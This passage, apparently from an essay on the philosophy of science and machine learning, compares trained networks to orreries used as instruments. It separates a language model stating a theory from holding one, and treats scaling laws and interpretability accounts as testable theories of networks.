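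A trained model is better described as an instrument. Astronomers once used orreries, clockwork models whose arms move as the planets do. An orrery can be accurate or inaccurate, and its user needs a convention for reading it, but it makes no claims. Internò and colleagues similarly propose treating a trained network as a fixed measuring instrument. However, an orrery's maker worked out the gears from an astronomical theory, whereas nobody worked out the network's weights, so its users have to test where they can trust it. The description fits language models less well, because their outputs include sentences that state theories. When a model prints Newton's law, the sentence designates a proposition by the conventions of English and algebra. The model's failure to apply the law in the force test is a reason to distinguish stating a theory from holding one.

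Scientists also need a theory of the network itself, whichever other description fits it. Bunge's scheme applies easily to such a theory, because the constructs belong to researchers and refer to a physical system. The contrast between black boxes and mechanisms applies here too. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data, are black-box theories of networks. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a partial theory of a mechanism. Either can be false, and researchers test them as they would test claims about a gas or a planet.
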